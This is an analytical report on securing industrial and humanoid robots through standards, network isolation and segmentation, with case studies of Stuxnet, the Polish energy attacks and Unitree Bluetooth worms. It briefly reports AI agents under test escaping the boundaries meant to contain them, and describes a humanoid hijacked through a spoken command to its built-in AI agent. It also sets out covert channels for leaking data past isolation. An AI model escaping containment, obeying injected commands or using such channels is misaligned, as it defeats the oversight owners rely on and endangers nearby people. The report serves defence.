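NIST's guide SP 800-82 arranges protection in five layers: management, physical security, network, hardware and software. For the network layer, it refers to the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's equipment into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, their controllers at level 1, supervision of a production line at level 2, supervision of the whole site at level 3, and business systems at levels 4 and 5. Firewalls should permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a controller at level 1.

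A modern robot fits this scheme badly. The G1 combines equipment from several levels in one body, and it connects to its maker's servers, which are beyond level 5, without passing through the levels in between. To follow the guide, an owner has to break up these connections, for instance by letting the robot communicate only with a local fleet server.

NIST advises owners to disable services they do not use and to allow only approved programs to run. Disabling unused services would have protected owners of Universal Robots arms who did not need the remote-command service with the serious flaw. Updates need more care than on office computers. Staff should test them on a separate system, install them during planned maintenance and have a way to recover if they fail. If a machine cannot be updated, the owner can put a small security device between it and the network.

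NIST's guide also discusses zero trust, which would address the weakness of trust within a zone by checking every request, including those from inside the boundary. But many controllers lack the functions this requires, and the guide recommends zero trust mainly for the upper levels.

The guide dates from September 2023, and NIST has begun to revise it. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), published on 22 January, proposes new or expanded guidance on artificial intelligence, cloud services, advanced wireless links and zero trust, all of which are relevant to robots.

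The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for robots, added a section on cybersecurity. The standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment, according to a contributor to ELE Times who has lectured on robot security. For this assessment it refers to IEC TS 63074, a technical specification that defers to IEC 62443. The contributor welcomed the change but wanted more emphasis on compliance with IEC 62443 itself. The new edition also has a section on local control, remote control and a single point of control, according to IDEC, a maker of industrial safety equipment. The United States has adopted the revised standard as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, according to ANSI, the American standards institute.

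The new provisions have two limits. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) describes them as cybersecurity requirements "pertaining to industrial robot safety", which suggests that they are not mainly meant for robots that leak floor plans without endangering anyone. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard on the robot itself, also excludes consumer products, medical and military robots, and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover robot vacuums, lawnmowers or a humanoid in a hotel lobby.

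### The agencies on AI, remote maintenance and manual operation

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary advice on AI in industrial plants to operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, published it on 3 December 2025.

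The agencies' main rule on access is that the plant should send out the data an AI system needs without giving the system a standing connection back in. That suits a model that predicts when a generator will fail, because its output is a recommendation that a person reads. The rule is harder to apply to a robot, because the model's output has to reach the motors. If the model runs on a distant server, it needs the kind of inbound path the agencies want to avoid, so the owner would have to run it on the robot or on a server at the site. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on the premises or without constant access to the vendor's cloud. They also want contracts to specify when the operator can switch AI features off.

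The agencies recommend limiting an AI system's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decision, because problems can otherwise escalate before anyone notices. A robot's inner control loop runs in milliseconds, so nobody can approve each movement. A person can approve a new task, a new working area or a new version of the model, and fixed limits on speed and force have to cover the rest. The agencies suggest similar measures for AI that rewrites control logic, including safety thresholds, readings from independent sensors, and points at which a person must step in.

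They are blunter about language models, writing that these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their table of typical uses puts language models in the business network, perhaps working on exported data, and smaller predictive models near the machines. A humanoid that runs a vision-language-action model reverses this arrangement, because it uses a model trained on language to control its motors. The table does not cover such a machine. The sensible reading is that the emergency stop and the speed limit must not depend on the model.

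NCSC's guidance, which appeared six weeks later and has most of the same co-authors, covers remote maintenance in more detail. It describes a brokered connection, in which an outside technician connects to a relay in the buffer network. The relay checks the technician's identity and passes the session on to the machine, so the machine is never directly exposed. Access should exist only while someone needs it, a practice called just-in-time access. NCSC prefers one well-maintained entry point for all contractors to a separate private tunnel for each, and it wants every action recorded under an individual's name. The technician's computer has to be at least as trustworthy as the machine it manages. Emergency accounts may bypass these controls, but any attempt to use one should trigger the security team's highest alarm.

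Both documents cover what to do when the technology fails. CISA and its partners want AI-run processes to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for the switch set in advance. They warn that staff who rely on AI lose the skills to operate the equipment by hand. NCSC asks whether work can continue manually after the connection fails, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. On a factory arm, a stored program with fixed positions might replace an AI planner. A humanoid that picks mixed goods may have no conventional program to fall back on, so the employer has to keep enough staff available to do the picking with trolleys.

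NCSC also asks owners to prepare and rehearse an isolation plan. On a network without internal boundaries, the only option is to cut all outside connections at once. A site with well-separated services can cut just the affected one, for example by revoking a contractor's access after an intruder enters the contractor's systems. A site with data diodes can close all other connections and still receive reports from its machines. The plan should also cover contracts, so that a supplier who normally works remotely has to send someone in person during isolation.

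The agencies support their recommendations with reasoning and illustrations but do not measure how much risk each step removes. NCSC calls its principles goals rather than minimum requirements. Several companies that sell industrial security products, including Darktrace, Fortinet and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the document on AI. But the recommendations are close to what NIST had already published, and many, such as removing default passwords, cost little.

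### Manufacturers' duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The measures described so far fall mainly to the owner, who cannot repair the robot's software. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, makes the manufacturer responsible for those repairs. The Act applies to products that contain software and can connect to a device or network, which includes most robots and their companion apps. A manufacturer's cloud service counts as part of the product if the product needs it for one of its functions. The Act exempts several categories, including medical devices, road vehicles and products developed exclusively for defence.

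Under the Act, manufacturers must assess a product's security risks and deliver it with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. They must keep a list of its software components, accept reports of flaws and supply free security updates throughout a support period of at least five years, or less if people are likely to use the product for less time. Where technically feasible, they must provide security updates separately from new functions, which helps an owner who wants the fix but not a change in the robot's behaviour. Hypershell, the exoskeleton maker that told researchers it was not accepting vulnerability reports, would have to change that policy for products it sells in the EU.

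The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Most of the remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027.

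The Act gives less protection to robots sold before 11 December 2027. Its reporting duty covers them, but its rules on design and updates apply only if someone substantially modifies the robot after that date. A company that buys robots in 2026 therefore cannot rely on the Act for five years of updates and would have to require them in the purchase contract.

### Ten humanoids in a warehouse

Suppose a company buys ten humanoids to move crates in a warehouse. The robots need software updates, a fleet server that assigns their jobs, and a maintenance contractor who works mostly from another city. The plan below is an invented example that applies the standards and guidance above.

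The company divides the site into five zones. The robot zone contains the humanoids, which have their own Wi-Fi network that blocks traffic between robots. The fleet zone contains the fleet server and a maintenance computer. The buffer zone sits between the fleet zone and everything outside it, and contains an update server, an exchange server for orders and reports, and a relay for the contractor. The office zone contains the order system and staff email. The safety zone contains the emergency stop buttons and gate sensors. These have a dedicated radio link to a stop circuit in each robot, because a cable cannot connect a wall button to a walking robot.

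The company sets a target of level 3 for the robots, the fleet server and the safety equipment, since an intruder there could injure someone. The buffer gets level 2 and the office level 1. A conduit takes the higher level of the zones it connects, so every connection to the fleet zone must meet level 3, even one from the buffer.

Apart from the safety link, the firewalls permit these connections and refuse all others:

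| Who opens the connection | To what | Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot | Fleet server | Collect jobs and approved updates, report position and faults | Both sides prove their identity |
| Office order system | Exchange server in the buffer | Leave orders, collect results | No access to the fleet zone |
| Fleet server | Exchange server in the buffer | Collect orders, leave results and copies of fault records | Fixed data format |
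| Update server in the buffer | The maker's download server | Fetch new software | One listed address |
| Fleet server | Update server in the buffer | Collect software that staff have approved | Valid signature from the maker |
| Contractor | Relay in the buffer | Remote maintenance | Named person, strong login, booked time |
| Maintenance computer | Relay in the buffer | Join the contractor's session | A supervisor starts and watches it |
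| Maintenance computer | One robot | Diagnosis and repair | Robot parked in a fenced bay |

When the maker publishes an update, the update server fetches it. Staff check the signature and install the software on one robot, which works in the fenced bay for a shift before the other nine receive the new version. If a knee joint overheats, the contractor books an hour, logs in to the relay and sees the maintenance computer's screen. The supervisor closes the session when the hour ends. The humanoids never communicate with the internet, and an infected office computer has no direct route to them.

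The plan still leaves several channels open, some because the work requires them. The fleet server, or anyone who takes it over, can send all ten robots to the same aisle through a connection that the firewall is supposed to allow. A signed update can still contain faults, because the signature proves only that it came from the maker. One shift in a test bay may not reveal an error that appears only on a wet ramp. The contractor could misuse a legitimate session, although the supervisor's presence and the recording make this harder to hide.

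Other channels bypass the firewalls. If the humanoids resemble the G1, each has a Bluetooth radio and perhaps its own access point. The company has to disable these on every robot and check them again after each update, because an update may switch them back on. If the maker has fitted a mobile modem, the humanoids also have a path to the vendor cloud that is not in the table. The contractor brings a laptop and possibly a USB stick to on-site visits, so the company should supply its own maintenance computer and scan any storage device. A printed sign or a shouted instruction may also influence a robot whose model responds to words.

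Unlike a controller bolted into a cabinet, humanoids also move, which the designers of most industrial zones did not have to consider. When a humanoid walks to the loading bay, its radios come within range of drivers' phones, and its cameras can see whatever people hold up. The company therefore needs rules about where the robots may go as well as where their messages may go.

Some of these problems are much easier to solve before the purchase. The company can ask the maker to demonstrate a humanoid working for a week with the vendor cloud blocked, installing an update from a local server, and running with Bluetooth off. If the robot cannot start without its cloud connection, the isolation plan will not work.

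### When isolation is worth its price

The case for isolation is strongest when a flaw has no fix, which is true of roughly half of the published robot flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database. The owner of an affected machine can stop using it, tolerate the risk or block the path to the flaw. Industrial equipment often stays in use for 15 or 20 years, according to Zeischke, and a maker may stop issuing updates long before then. Blocking the path may then be the only affordable protection. It can also be the quickest, because an owner can add a firewall rule the same day, while an update needs testing and a pause in production.

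The NCSC accepts this reasoning only as a temporary solution. It tells owners to treat obsolete products as untrusted and to set a date for replacing them. It counts even current software as obsolete if its operating system no longer receives updates. It also recognises "self-established obsolescence", in which a fix exists but the owner chooses not to install it. This can easily happen with an isolated robot. Each missed update leaves another known flaw in place, so over time the owner depends more on the boundary, and the robot becomes easier to attack for an intruder who gets through.

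Isolation also deprives the owner of information. The G1's maker could use the joint readings in the robot's status reports to notice a motor failing across many customers' machines. Blocking the reports protects the owner's data but rules out any warning based on them. An owner could collect the readings on site or send them out through a data diode, but only if the robot provides them in a form that someone other than its maker can read. Security staff also can't monitor the robot unless its logs reach them by another route.

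The effect of losing cloud functions varies more from robot to robot. A welding arm with a stored program may lose nothing its operators would notice. A humanoid that relies on a remote model to understand speech or plan tasks may lose those abilities and be able to do little more than walk. Running the model on site restores them if the maker permits it and the owner can afford the computers, but the owner then has another server to protect and update.

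A buffer with its own update server avoids part of this problem because fixes still arrive, though later than over a direct connection. While staff spend days testing a fix, attackers who study the published version may learn how to exploit the flaw. The delay doesn't matter for an arm whose maker went out of business years ago, and a strict boundary sacrifices very little there. But for a humanoid that receives a security fix every month, the company in the example has to pay for people who can test twelve releases a year. Otherwise, its isolated robots will soon be running software with publicly known flaws.

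## How well isolation has held

The second premise of the confinement claim is that the boundary around an isolated network holds. If it doesn't, the owner has accepted slower updates and lost functions for no benefit. The most thorough public investigations of broken boundaries concern power stations and other industrial plants, but they are relevant to robots, which depend on the same kinds of firewalls, maintenance contractors and mobile links.

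### Stuxnet and the air gap

Stuxnet was a malicious program that sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant. It probably reached the plant in late 2007, and security researchers discovered it in 2010. *Fully Operational*, Zetter's (2025) testimony to a subcommittee of the US Congress, describes the plant's systems as air-gapped, by which she means they had no direct connection to the internet. They could still have been connected to other networks. Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes an account in which the attackers faced 15 firewalls, three data diodes and an intrusion detection system. Those numbers may be rhetorical, and a plant with data diodes would have had at least a one-way link to another network. It remains unclear exactly how isolated the plant was, but in both accounts the attackers relied on people to get the program inside.

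Langner (2017), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, distinguishes two versions of the program. Someone had to install the first by hand, probably on a portable computer that engineers used to set up the plant's controllers, or pass it on using a USB stick that held an infected configuration file. The second could copy itself onto USB sticks and between computers on a trusted network, which Langner takes as a sign that the attackers had lost direct access to authorised staff's computers.

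The sources disagree on whether the carriers knew what they were carrying. Zetter says the attackers needed an insider to deliver the code secretly. In the account in Schneier's post, infecting contractors' devices and USB sticks was enough, because the contractors sooner or later took them to the plant. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) allows for either a knowing or an unknowing carrier and labels its scenario speculation.

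Symantec's data do support an indirect route. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. From 3,280 recovered copies, the company traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers targeted one of these organisations three times. They seem to have tried to infect computers around the plant and wait for someone to carry the program inside, although the recovered copies are only a sample.

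Once inside, the first version closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges, and the second changed the speed of their rotors. Both kept the sabotage off the operators' screens. The engineers knew the centrifuges had a problem but could not find the cause, so for almost three years they did not learn that anyone had crossed the boundary.

The boundary also failed to keep Stuxnet in. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, while Zetter puts the number in the millions. Symantec's figure is probably too low, because it includes only computers that could contact the attackers' servers, but neither figure is reliable. Stuxnet copied itself only within trusted networks and through USB sticks, and Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error released it onto the internet, where it spread at random. Contractors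 took infected laptops to their other customers, some of whom had remote connections to sites on other continents.

Stuxnet did not sabotage the computers it infected elsewhere, because the attackers had programmed it to act only on equipment configured like that at Natanz. Isolation did not protect those computers, and a less selective program that spread the same way could have done damage everywhere it reached.

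Stuxnet showed that an attack can reach a machine that has no network connection. Eric Byres, a controls engineer, later called protection by air gaps the leading myth of industrial security. He argued that plants need a steady supply of new programs, fixes and recipes, and that disconnecting the network only moves this traffic onto laptops and USB sticks. Stefan Woronka, who was responsible for industrial security services at Siemens, which made the controllers Stuxnet attacked, said that the completely isolated control system "is history". Langner also considers the renewed emphasis on air gaps a misreading of the attack.

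*Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), a reply to Byres, argues that the most sensitive plants still use true air gaps and that one-way links provide most of the same protection elsewhere. Its author had just joined a company that sells such links, but the argument has some merit. Byres is right that maintenance reopens the gap, but Stuxnet is weak evidence that the gap is useless, because its makers had to recruit or infect people with access to the plant. Zetter says that the gap made their work difficult. A robot owner with an air gap can expect it to stop most remote intruders, and the main remaining risk is the laptop that a technician connects for maintenance.

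### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturing company in Poland. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, concluded in its January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the same group was responsible for all the attacks.

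The attackers' targets included at least 30 farms. Each farm connected to the grid through a substation, where a single device served as both the firewall and the entry point for remote maintenance. The entry point was exposed to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Many of the sites had segmented their networks, but the attackers had administrator rights on the device that separated the segments, so they could give themselves access to all of them.

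The attackers then damaged the substations' controllers and other equipment, much of which still had default passwords. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms continued to generate electricity. CERT Polska does not attribute the continued generation to the boundary, and warns that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk.

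Separation did help at some farms, where the computer that displays the state of the substation had a different administrator password from the one the attackers knew. The attackers tried to break it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. Polish grid operators also usually require control messages to travel over a serial link, a simple cable connection that carries only a narrow industrial protocol. According to CERT Polska, this reduces the chance that an intruder in a substation can attack the operator's own network. That argument about design is sound, but the incident did not clearly test it.

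The US agency CISA drew a similar lesson, advising plant operators to change default passwords immediately and require suppliers to enforce such changes in future, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, adds a case closer to the situation of many robots. The attackers had also gone from one of the wind farms into a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Both sites had equipment on a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with them. The operator required a serial link for control messages at the wind farm but had set no rules for the mobile router's administration page. The attackers used the router to reach the private network, where any device could contact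 any other. One of those devices was a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password and was also connected to the plant's control network.

The attackers explored this network for about a week before they shut down the steam turbine and the water treatment system. The operators restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Because maintenance was under way, the plant at first blamed a contractor's engineers and reported the outage for information only. The attackers had also wrecked the controller they had entered through, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out their route.

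CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack through a private mobile network. It surveyed organisations that use such networks and found that the permissive setting was common in Poland, though it gives no figures. It now advises plants to trust a private network outside their control no more than they trust the internet. Quarta and colleagues had warned of the same weakness in the mobile service boxes of industrial robots, and the Polish case shows that attackers can find and use such a path.

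| Site | Boundary | How the attackers passed it | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | No direct internet connection | People carried infected devices inside | The attackers wanted gradual damage to one type of plant |
| Wind and solar farms | Firewall and network segments | They took over the firewall | Some computers had different passwords, and generation continued without remote control |
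| Large heat and power plant | Firewall with remote access | They used accounts that required no second proof of identity | Security software stopped the file-destroying program on more than 100 computers |
| Smaller heat and power plant | Firewall, with a private mobile network beside it | They used a controller with a factory password | Operators noticed the outage and had backups |

The attackers tried twice, three days apart, to log in to the smaller plant's firewall from inside the plant. Both attempts failed, but by then the attackers were already on the network that the firewall was supposed to protect.

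### What the numbers show about segmentation

These cases do not show how often boundaries hold, because investigators write reports about intruders who got in, while an attack that a firewall blocks may leave only a log entry. Some failures also go uncounted, and the one at the smaller Polish plant could easily have been among them if CERT Polska had accepted the first explanation.

A better test would compare losses at similar sites with and without segmentation, perhaps using insurance claims. Another would release a harmless test program on both kinds of network and count the machines it reached. Few such results are public for industrial plants, and there seem to be none for robots. Most available figures count openings in network boundaries, which are easier to measure than the harm the boundaries prevent.

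More than a decade ago, Sean McGurk, a former director of the US government's national cybersecurity centre, reported that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his teams had never found a control network that was separate from the company's office network. On average they found 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases up to 250. He did not describe how the companies came to be assessed, so the average may not hold for industry as a whole, and practice may have improved since.

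Zetter cites a 2013 scan that found 30,000 systems on the internet whose remote-control software required no login. They included two hydroelectric plants in New York and the ventilation system of a mine in Romania. The scan shows that many owners had not effectively isolated their systems, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of comparable systems that were properly isolated.

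Each additional connection increases the chance that an intruder gets in. Suppose each connection has a 1% chance of letting an intruder in during a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* connections fails is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 11 connections and 92% for 250. The 1% is invented, but for any small figure, the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of connections while the total risk is low. In that range, removing half the connections cuts the risk by nearly half, even if the rest are no more secure than before.

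The assumption that barriers fail independently is doubtful. If two barriers each fail in 1 case out of 100, and do so independently, both fail in 1 case out of 10,000. If they have the same administrator password, the chance that both fail may be close to 1 in 100. CERT Polska reports that companies in the energy industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, which may help explain how the attackers got into so many farms. A company that installs identical firewalls with identical passwords around each group of robots would have the same problem.

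Human intruders caused all the incidents above. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how AI agents under test in 2026 also crossed boundaries meant to contain them.

### The Vision 60 and trust inside the boundary

How much harm follows a breach depends on how much authentication the machines inside the network require of one another. Ghost Robotics' four-legged Vision 60 requires very little. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory published by the Spanish agency INCIBE on 27 July 2026, describes three flaws that an attacker can exploit only from the robot's local network. The first is the missing login on the administration page, mentioned earlier.

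The second flaw is that the robot does not properly check who is connected. An intruder can join while the legitimate operator is using the robot, watch the video and partly interact with the robot, without disconnecting the operator or attracting attention. The third flaw is that nothing proves a message is genuine and unaltered, so an intruder can cut the operator off, send their own commands and prevent the operator from regaining control. This may be the most serious of the three for a heavy machine among people. The advisory does not discuss whether the robot has a stop that works without the network, so an owner would need to find out.

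An earlier advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (17 October 2025), shows how easily someone could get onto the robot's internal network. The robot's router gives a network address to any device plugged into one of its ports, and the internal software requires no authentication by default, so anyone who connects can read all the robot's data. Someone with brief physical access could also attach a radio and then work from a distance. The maker's app also contained encrypted passwords for the robot's Wi-Fi and its computer. INCIBE warns that an attacker could use these to join the Wi-Fi and take full control of the robot.

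The most severe flaw in the 2025 advisory, scored 9.2 out of 10, was that the link between the robot and its control tablet had neither encryption nor authentication. An attacker could therefore impersonate the tablet and take full control. INCIBE notes that operators can connect to the robot over Wi-Fi or 4G.

The two advisories cover different software versions, and neither lists a fix. INCIBE records no known attacks that used the flaws. It rates their impact as high for the robot itself and none for other computer systems. On that assessment, a successful attack would take over one robot without automatically endangering the rest of the network, though it might still harm a person standing next to the robot.

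An owner who cannot repair the software can still reduce the number of people and devices inside the network boundary by using a strong, unique Wi-Fi password, covering the robot's ports, keeping visitors' devices off its network, and avoiding a mobile connection unless the work requires one. These measures make a breach less likely, but limiting what an intruder can do after a breach would require zero-trust checks in the robot itself.

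### Leaks through shared physical resources

A robot may leak information even if no one can connect to it. Malicious software that has already reached an isolated computer could use one of Lampson's covert channels, running the processor hard for one second to represent a 1 and leaving it idle for one second to represent a 0. This changes the computer's heat, fan noise, power consumption and faint radio emissions, and someone outside who can measure any of these can read the message.

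ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *The Air Gap Myth and Reality* mentions several demonstrations that isolation can be bypassed. In 2014, researchers used FM radio frequencies to send data from an isolated computer with no communications equipment to a nearby mobile phone. Software inside an isolated computer can also send data by varying any other physical quantity that someone outside can detect.

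An owner could close every such channel only by removing everything the machine shares with its surroundings. A computer can run on a battery in a shielded, soundproof room, but a working robot has to move around in front of people and share their floor, air and light. Compromised software could hide a message in the length of the pauses between the robot's steps, and an observer might notice only a slight hesitation.

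Such leaks are less alarming because malicious software must first get inside by another route, such as a USB stick or a contractor's laptop, and because most of these channels are slow. If the software can switch a resource between *n* distinguishable states every *T* seconds, the channel carries at most log₂(*n*)/*T* bits per second. With two states and one switch per second, the limit is 1 bit per second. Noise lowers this limit. If the receiver misreads one signal in ten at random, it falls to about 0.53 bits per second.

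Even at one bit per second, one of the G1's 4.5-kilobyte status reports would take ten hours to send, and the 456 megabytes of property maps on the Hookii mower would take more than a century. An owner protecting video, maps and recordings can usually tolerate a channel this slow and spend the money on closing faster ones.

Even a slow leak can expose a small secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would get out in a little over four minutes, and a single bit is enough to reveal whether anyone is at home. The damage depends on how long the secret stays valuable and how much it gives access to. At one bit per minute, a key that every robot of a model shares for years is still worth stealing, but a key that belongs to one robot and expires within the hour would be useless before it had fully leaked.

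## Spread between robots and faults they share

The third premise of the confinement claim is that no robot outside the boundary already has the fault or can catch it. Keeping robots apart can stop an infection, because an infection needs a signal to travel from a compromised robot to the next one. Separation has no effect on a common-cause fault, which is a defect the robots already share.

A worm can spread only to robots that it can contact and that have a flaw it can exploit. Robots of the same make often have the same flaws, and the best-known demonstrations all involve robots from Unitree.

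### UniPwn

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw they named UniPwn, in Unitree's Bluetooth setup service, that gave anyone in range root access. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoids G1 and H1 as affected, and Makris and Finisterre's paper adds a third humanoid. The magazine knew of no earlier major public attack on a commercial humanoid. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a group of security researchers, classes the flaw as command injection, meaning the robot ran an outsider's text as if it were one of its own commands. The group confirmed the flaw in Go2 firmware versions 1.0.19 to 1.1.8 and G1 firmware versions 1.30 to 1.4.4.

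Makris and Finisterre called the flaw wormable and warned of "a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention". A botnet is a group of compromised machines controlled by one person. Their published demonstration only made a robot restart, however, and neither IEEE Spectrum nor AHA! reports a test in which one robot infected another. The claim is still plausible because the attack needs little more than a computer and a Bluetooth radio, which the affected robots have. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that the spread would depend on how owners configure and update their robots.

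Unitree was slow to respond. The researchers first contacted the company on 14 May, and on 20 July it indicated that a fix might take years. It then stopped answering, so they disclosed the vulnerability publicly. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, but AHA! found on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed it.

Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth. Isolated Wi-Fi limits what an intruder can reach from a compromised robot, but only disabling Bluetooth would stop the worm. Disabling it may be difficult for an ordinary owner, as Mayoral-Vilches told the magazine that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

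### UniBLEed

Olivier Laflamme's Bluetooth attack on the G1, which he published on 27 August 2026 as UniBLEed, is better evidence of spread because he tested the spread on two robots in one room. He reproduced the flaws on four G1 EDU robots with firmware between 1.4.5 and 1.5.2, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian-language news report. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classes the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function and scores it 7.7 out of 10.

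*A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), from the Bluetooth newsletter Novel Bits, repeats the claim that the attack could pass from one G1 to the next indefinitely. A test with two robots can only show that a single jump works, not whether the second robot would infect a third or how often a jump would fail among dozens of radios. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), Paganini also considers it unclear how far a chain reaction would spread, though he finds the possibility hard to ignore in a warehouse or laboratory with many G1s.

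The affected versions begin just after the last one in which AHA! had confirmed UniPwn, and Unitree seems to have improved the setup service between the two. One key had previously worked on every robot, but an attacker now needed each robot's own key, which was easy to get only because of the flaw in Unitree's server. Spreading from one robot to the next therefore depended on that server as well as on radio, and Unitree could stop the spread at the server.

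It did so between 1 July and 6 August 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report. According to The Hacker News, the correction stops the attack in the form he demonstrated. An intruder now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. Robots whose keys had already leaked remain exposed until their owners install firmware that removes the underlying flaws. The September version reportedly removes them, but it is untested.

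Unitree also paid Laflamme for his work, $5,000 according to Paganini and $6,700 according to Modern Robotics. Laflamme described the cooperation as close to ideal, much better than what Makris and Finisterre had experienced a year earlier. Unitree had set up a security department in the meantime.

### Darknavy's offline robot

Researchers from the security firm Darknavy reportedly made one robot infect another at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai in 2025. According to the technology blog Fanatical Futurist (2025), Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai took over a Unitree humanoid with a spoken command that exploited a flaw in its built-in AI agent. OODA Loop reports that the humanoid then used short-range wireless signals to infect a second robot that was not connected to any network. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, which quotes another news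 site, adds that this took minutes.

If these reports are accurate, a robot could still be reached after it was taken off the network. The second robot still had a radio that accepted messages, so it was not air-gapped. Disconnecting a robot from Wi-Fi and doing nothing else would leave it in the same condition.

The evidence that a second, offline robot was infected is weak. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, describes watching Qu take over a humanoid in about a minute, after which it rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. The article does not mention a second robot. Qu's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the summary of a talk that the Darknavy team gave in Hamburg in December 2025, does not mention one either. It covers takeovers by Bluetooth, by Wi-Fi, through the cloud and over LoRa, the radio system that links the robot to its handheld controller.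 The infection of the offline robot is therefore best treated as a reported demonstration that outsiders cannot yet check.

The Hamburg talk revealed a shared flaw that will last longer than the ones in the setup service. The link to the handheld controller has no encryption and only very weak authentication, according to heise's *39C3*, a report on the talk. Unitree replied that it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware, so owners of existing robots cannot fix the radio chip with a software update. The researchers put sales of the G1 at more than 50,000.

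### How many robots an infection would reach

A successful jump between two robots does not imply an epidemic. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number *R*, the average number of others that one infected individual infects while everyone else is still vulnerable. For robots:

*R* = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days infected

Suppose a transport robot on a large site comes within range of four other robots a day, each contact has a 10% chance of passing on the infection, and staff take five days to discover the infection and repair the robot. *R* is then 4 × 0.1 × 5 = 2. These inputs are invented, because nobody has published measurements for robots.

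If *R* is below 1, the infection dies out. At *R* = 0.8, for example, one infected robot leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 infections, including the first. Above 1, the infection can spread through much of the fleet, and a short equation gives the share *z* that it eventually reaches. Each infected robot passes on the infection *R* times on average, to robots picked at random, some of which may already have it. If a share *z* of the fleet becomes infected, the average robot is on the receiving end *Rz* times. When these events are independent, the chance that a given robot escapes all of them is exp(−*Rz*). The robots that escape make up the remaining share, 1 − *z*, so:

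*z* = 1 − exp(−*Rz*)

For *R* = 2, the solution is about 0.80, so the infection reaches about 80% of the robots. Under the same assumptions, an infection that starts with one robot has about a 20% chance of dying out early. The table shows how site conditions change the result.

| Change to the example | *R* | Share of all robots infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 80% |
| Robots meet eight others a day | 4 | 98% |
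| Staff repair infected robots after three days | 1.2 | 31% |
| A quarter of the robots have Bluetooth off, or are of an unaffected model | 1.5 | 44% |
| Half the robots have Bluetooth off, or are of an unaffected model | 1 | Close to zero |

If each infected robot would infect two others on average (*R* = 2), disabling Bluetooth on half the robots protects the other half too, because the infection can no longer reach enough robots to keep spreading. In general, an owner has to disable it on a share of at least 1 − 1/*R*. Mixing models works in the same way, but only if the models do not share the flaw. Mixing Go2 dogs and G1 humanoids would not have helped against UniPwn, which affected both.

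The equation assumes that a repaired robot cannot be infected again. If staff only wipe its software and restart it, its neighbours can reinfect it. With *R* = 2, the infection would then settle at half the robots at any time, until a fix arrived or staff separated the robots. An owner of UniPwn-affected robots could have faced this in October 2025, when wiping was possible but the available updates did not help.

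### Robots that stand still and robots that walk

The equation also assumes that contacts are random, so that any robot might meet any other. Stationary robots can infect only the same few neighbours, which are often within range of one another, so many transmissions reach robots that are already infected.

If robots stand at random points on a large floor and always infect every robot within range, the infection spreads without limit only when each robot has an average of at least about 4.5 neighbours in range. Below this percolation threshold, the robots form separate clusters, and the infection stops at the edge of the cluster where it began. With a range of 10 metres, each robot's signal covers π × 10² ≈ 314 square metres, so the threshold is about one robot per 70 square metres. An average of four neighbours is too few for unlimited spread, although four contacts per robot would be enough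 to infect 98% of the fleet if they were chosen at random from the whole fleet.

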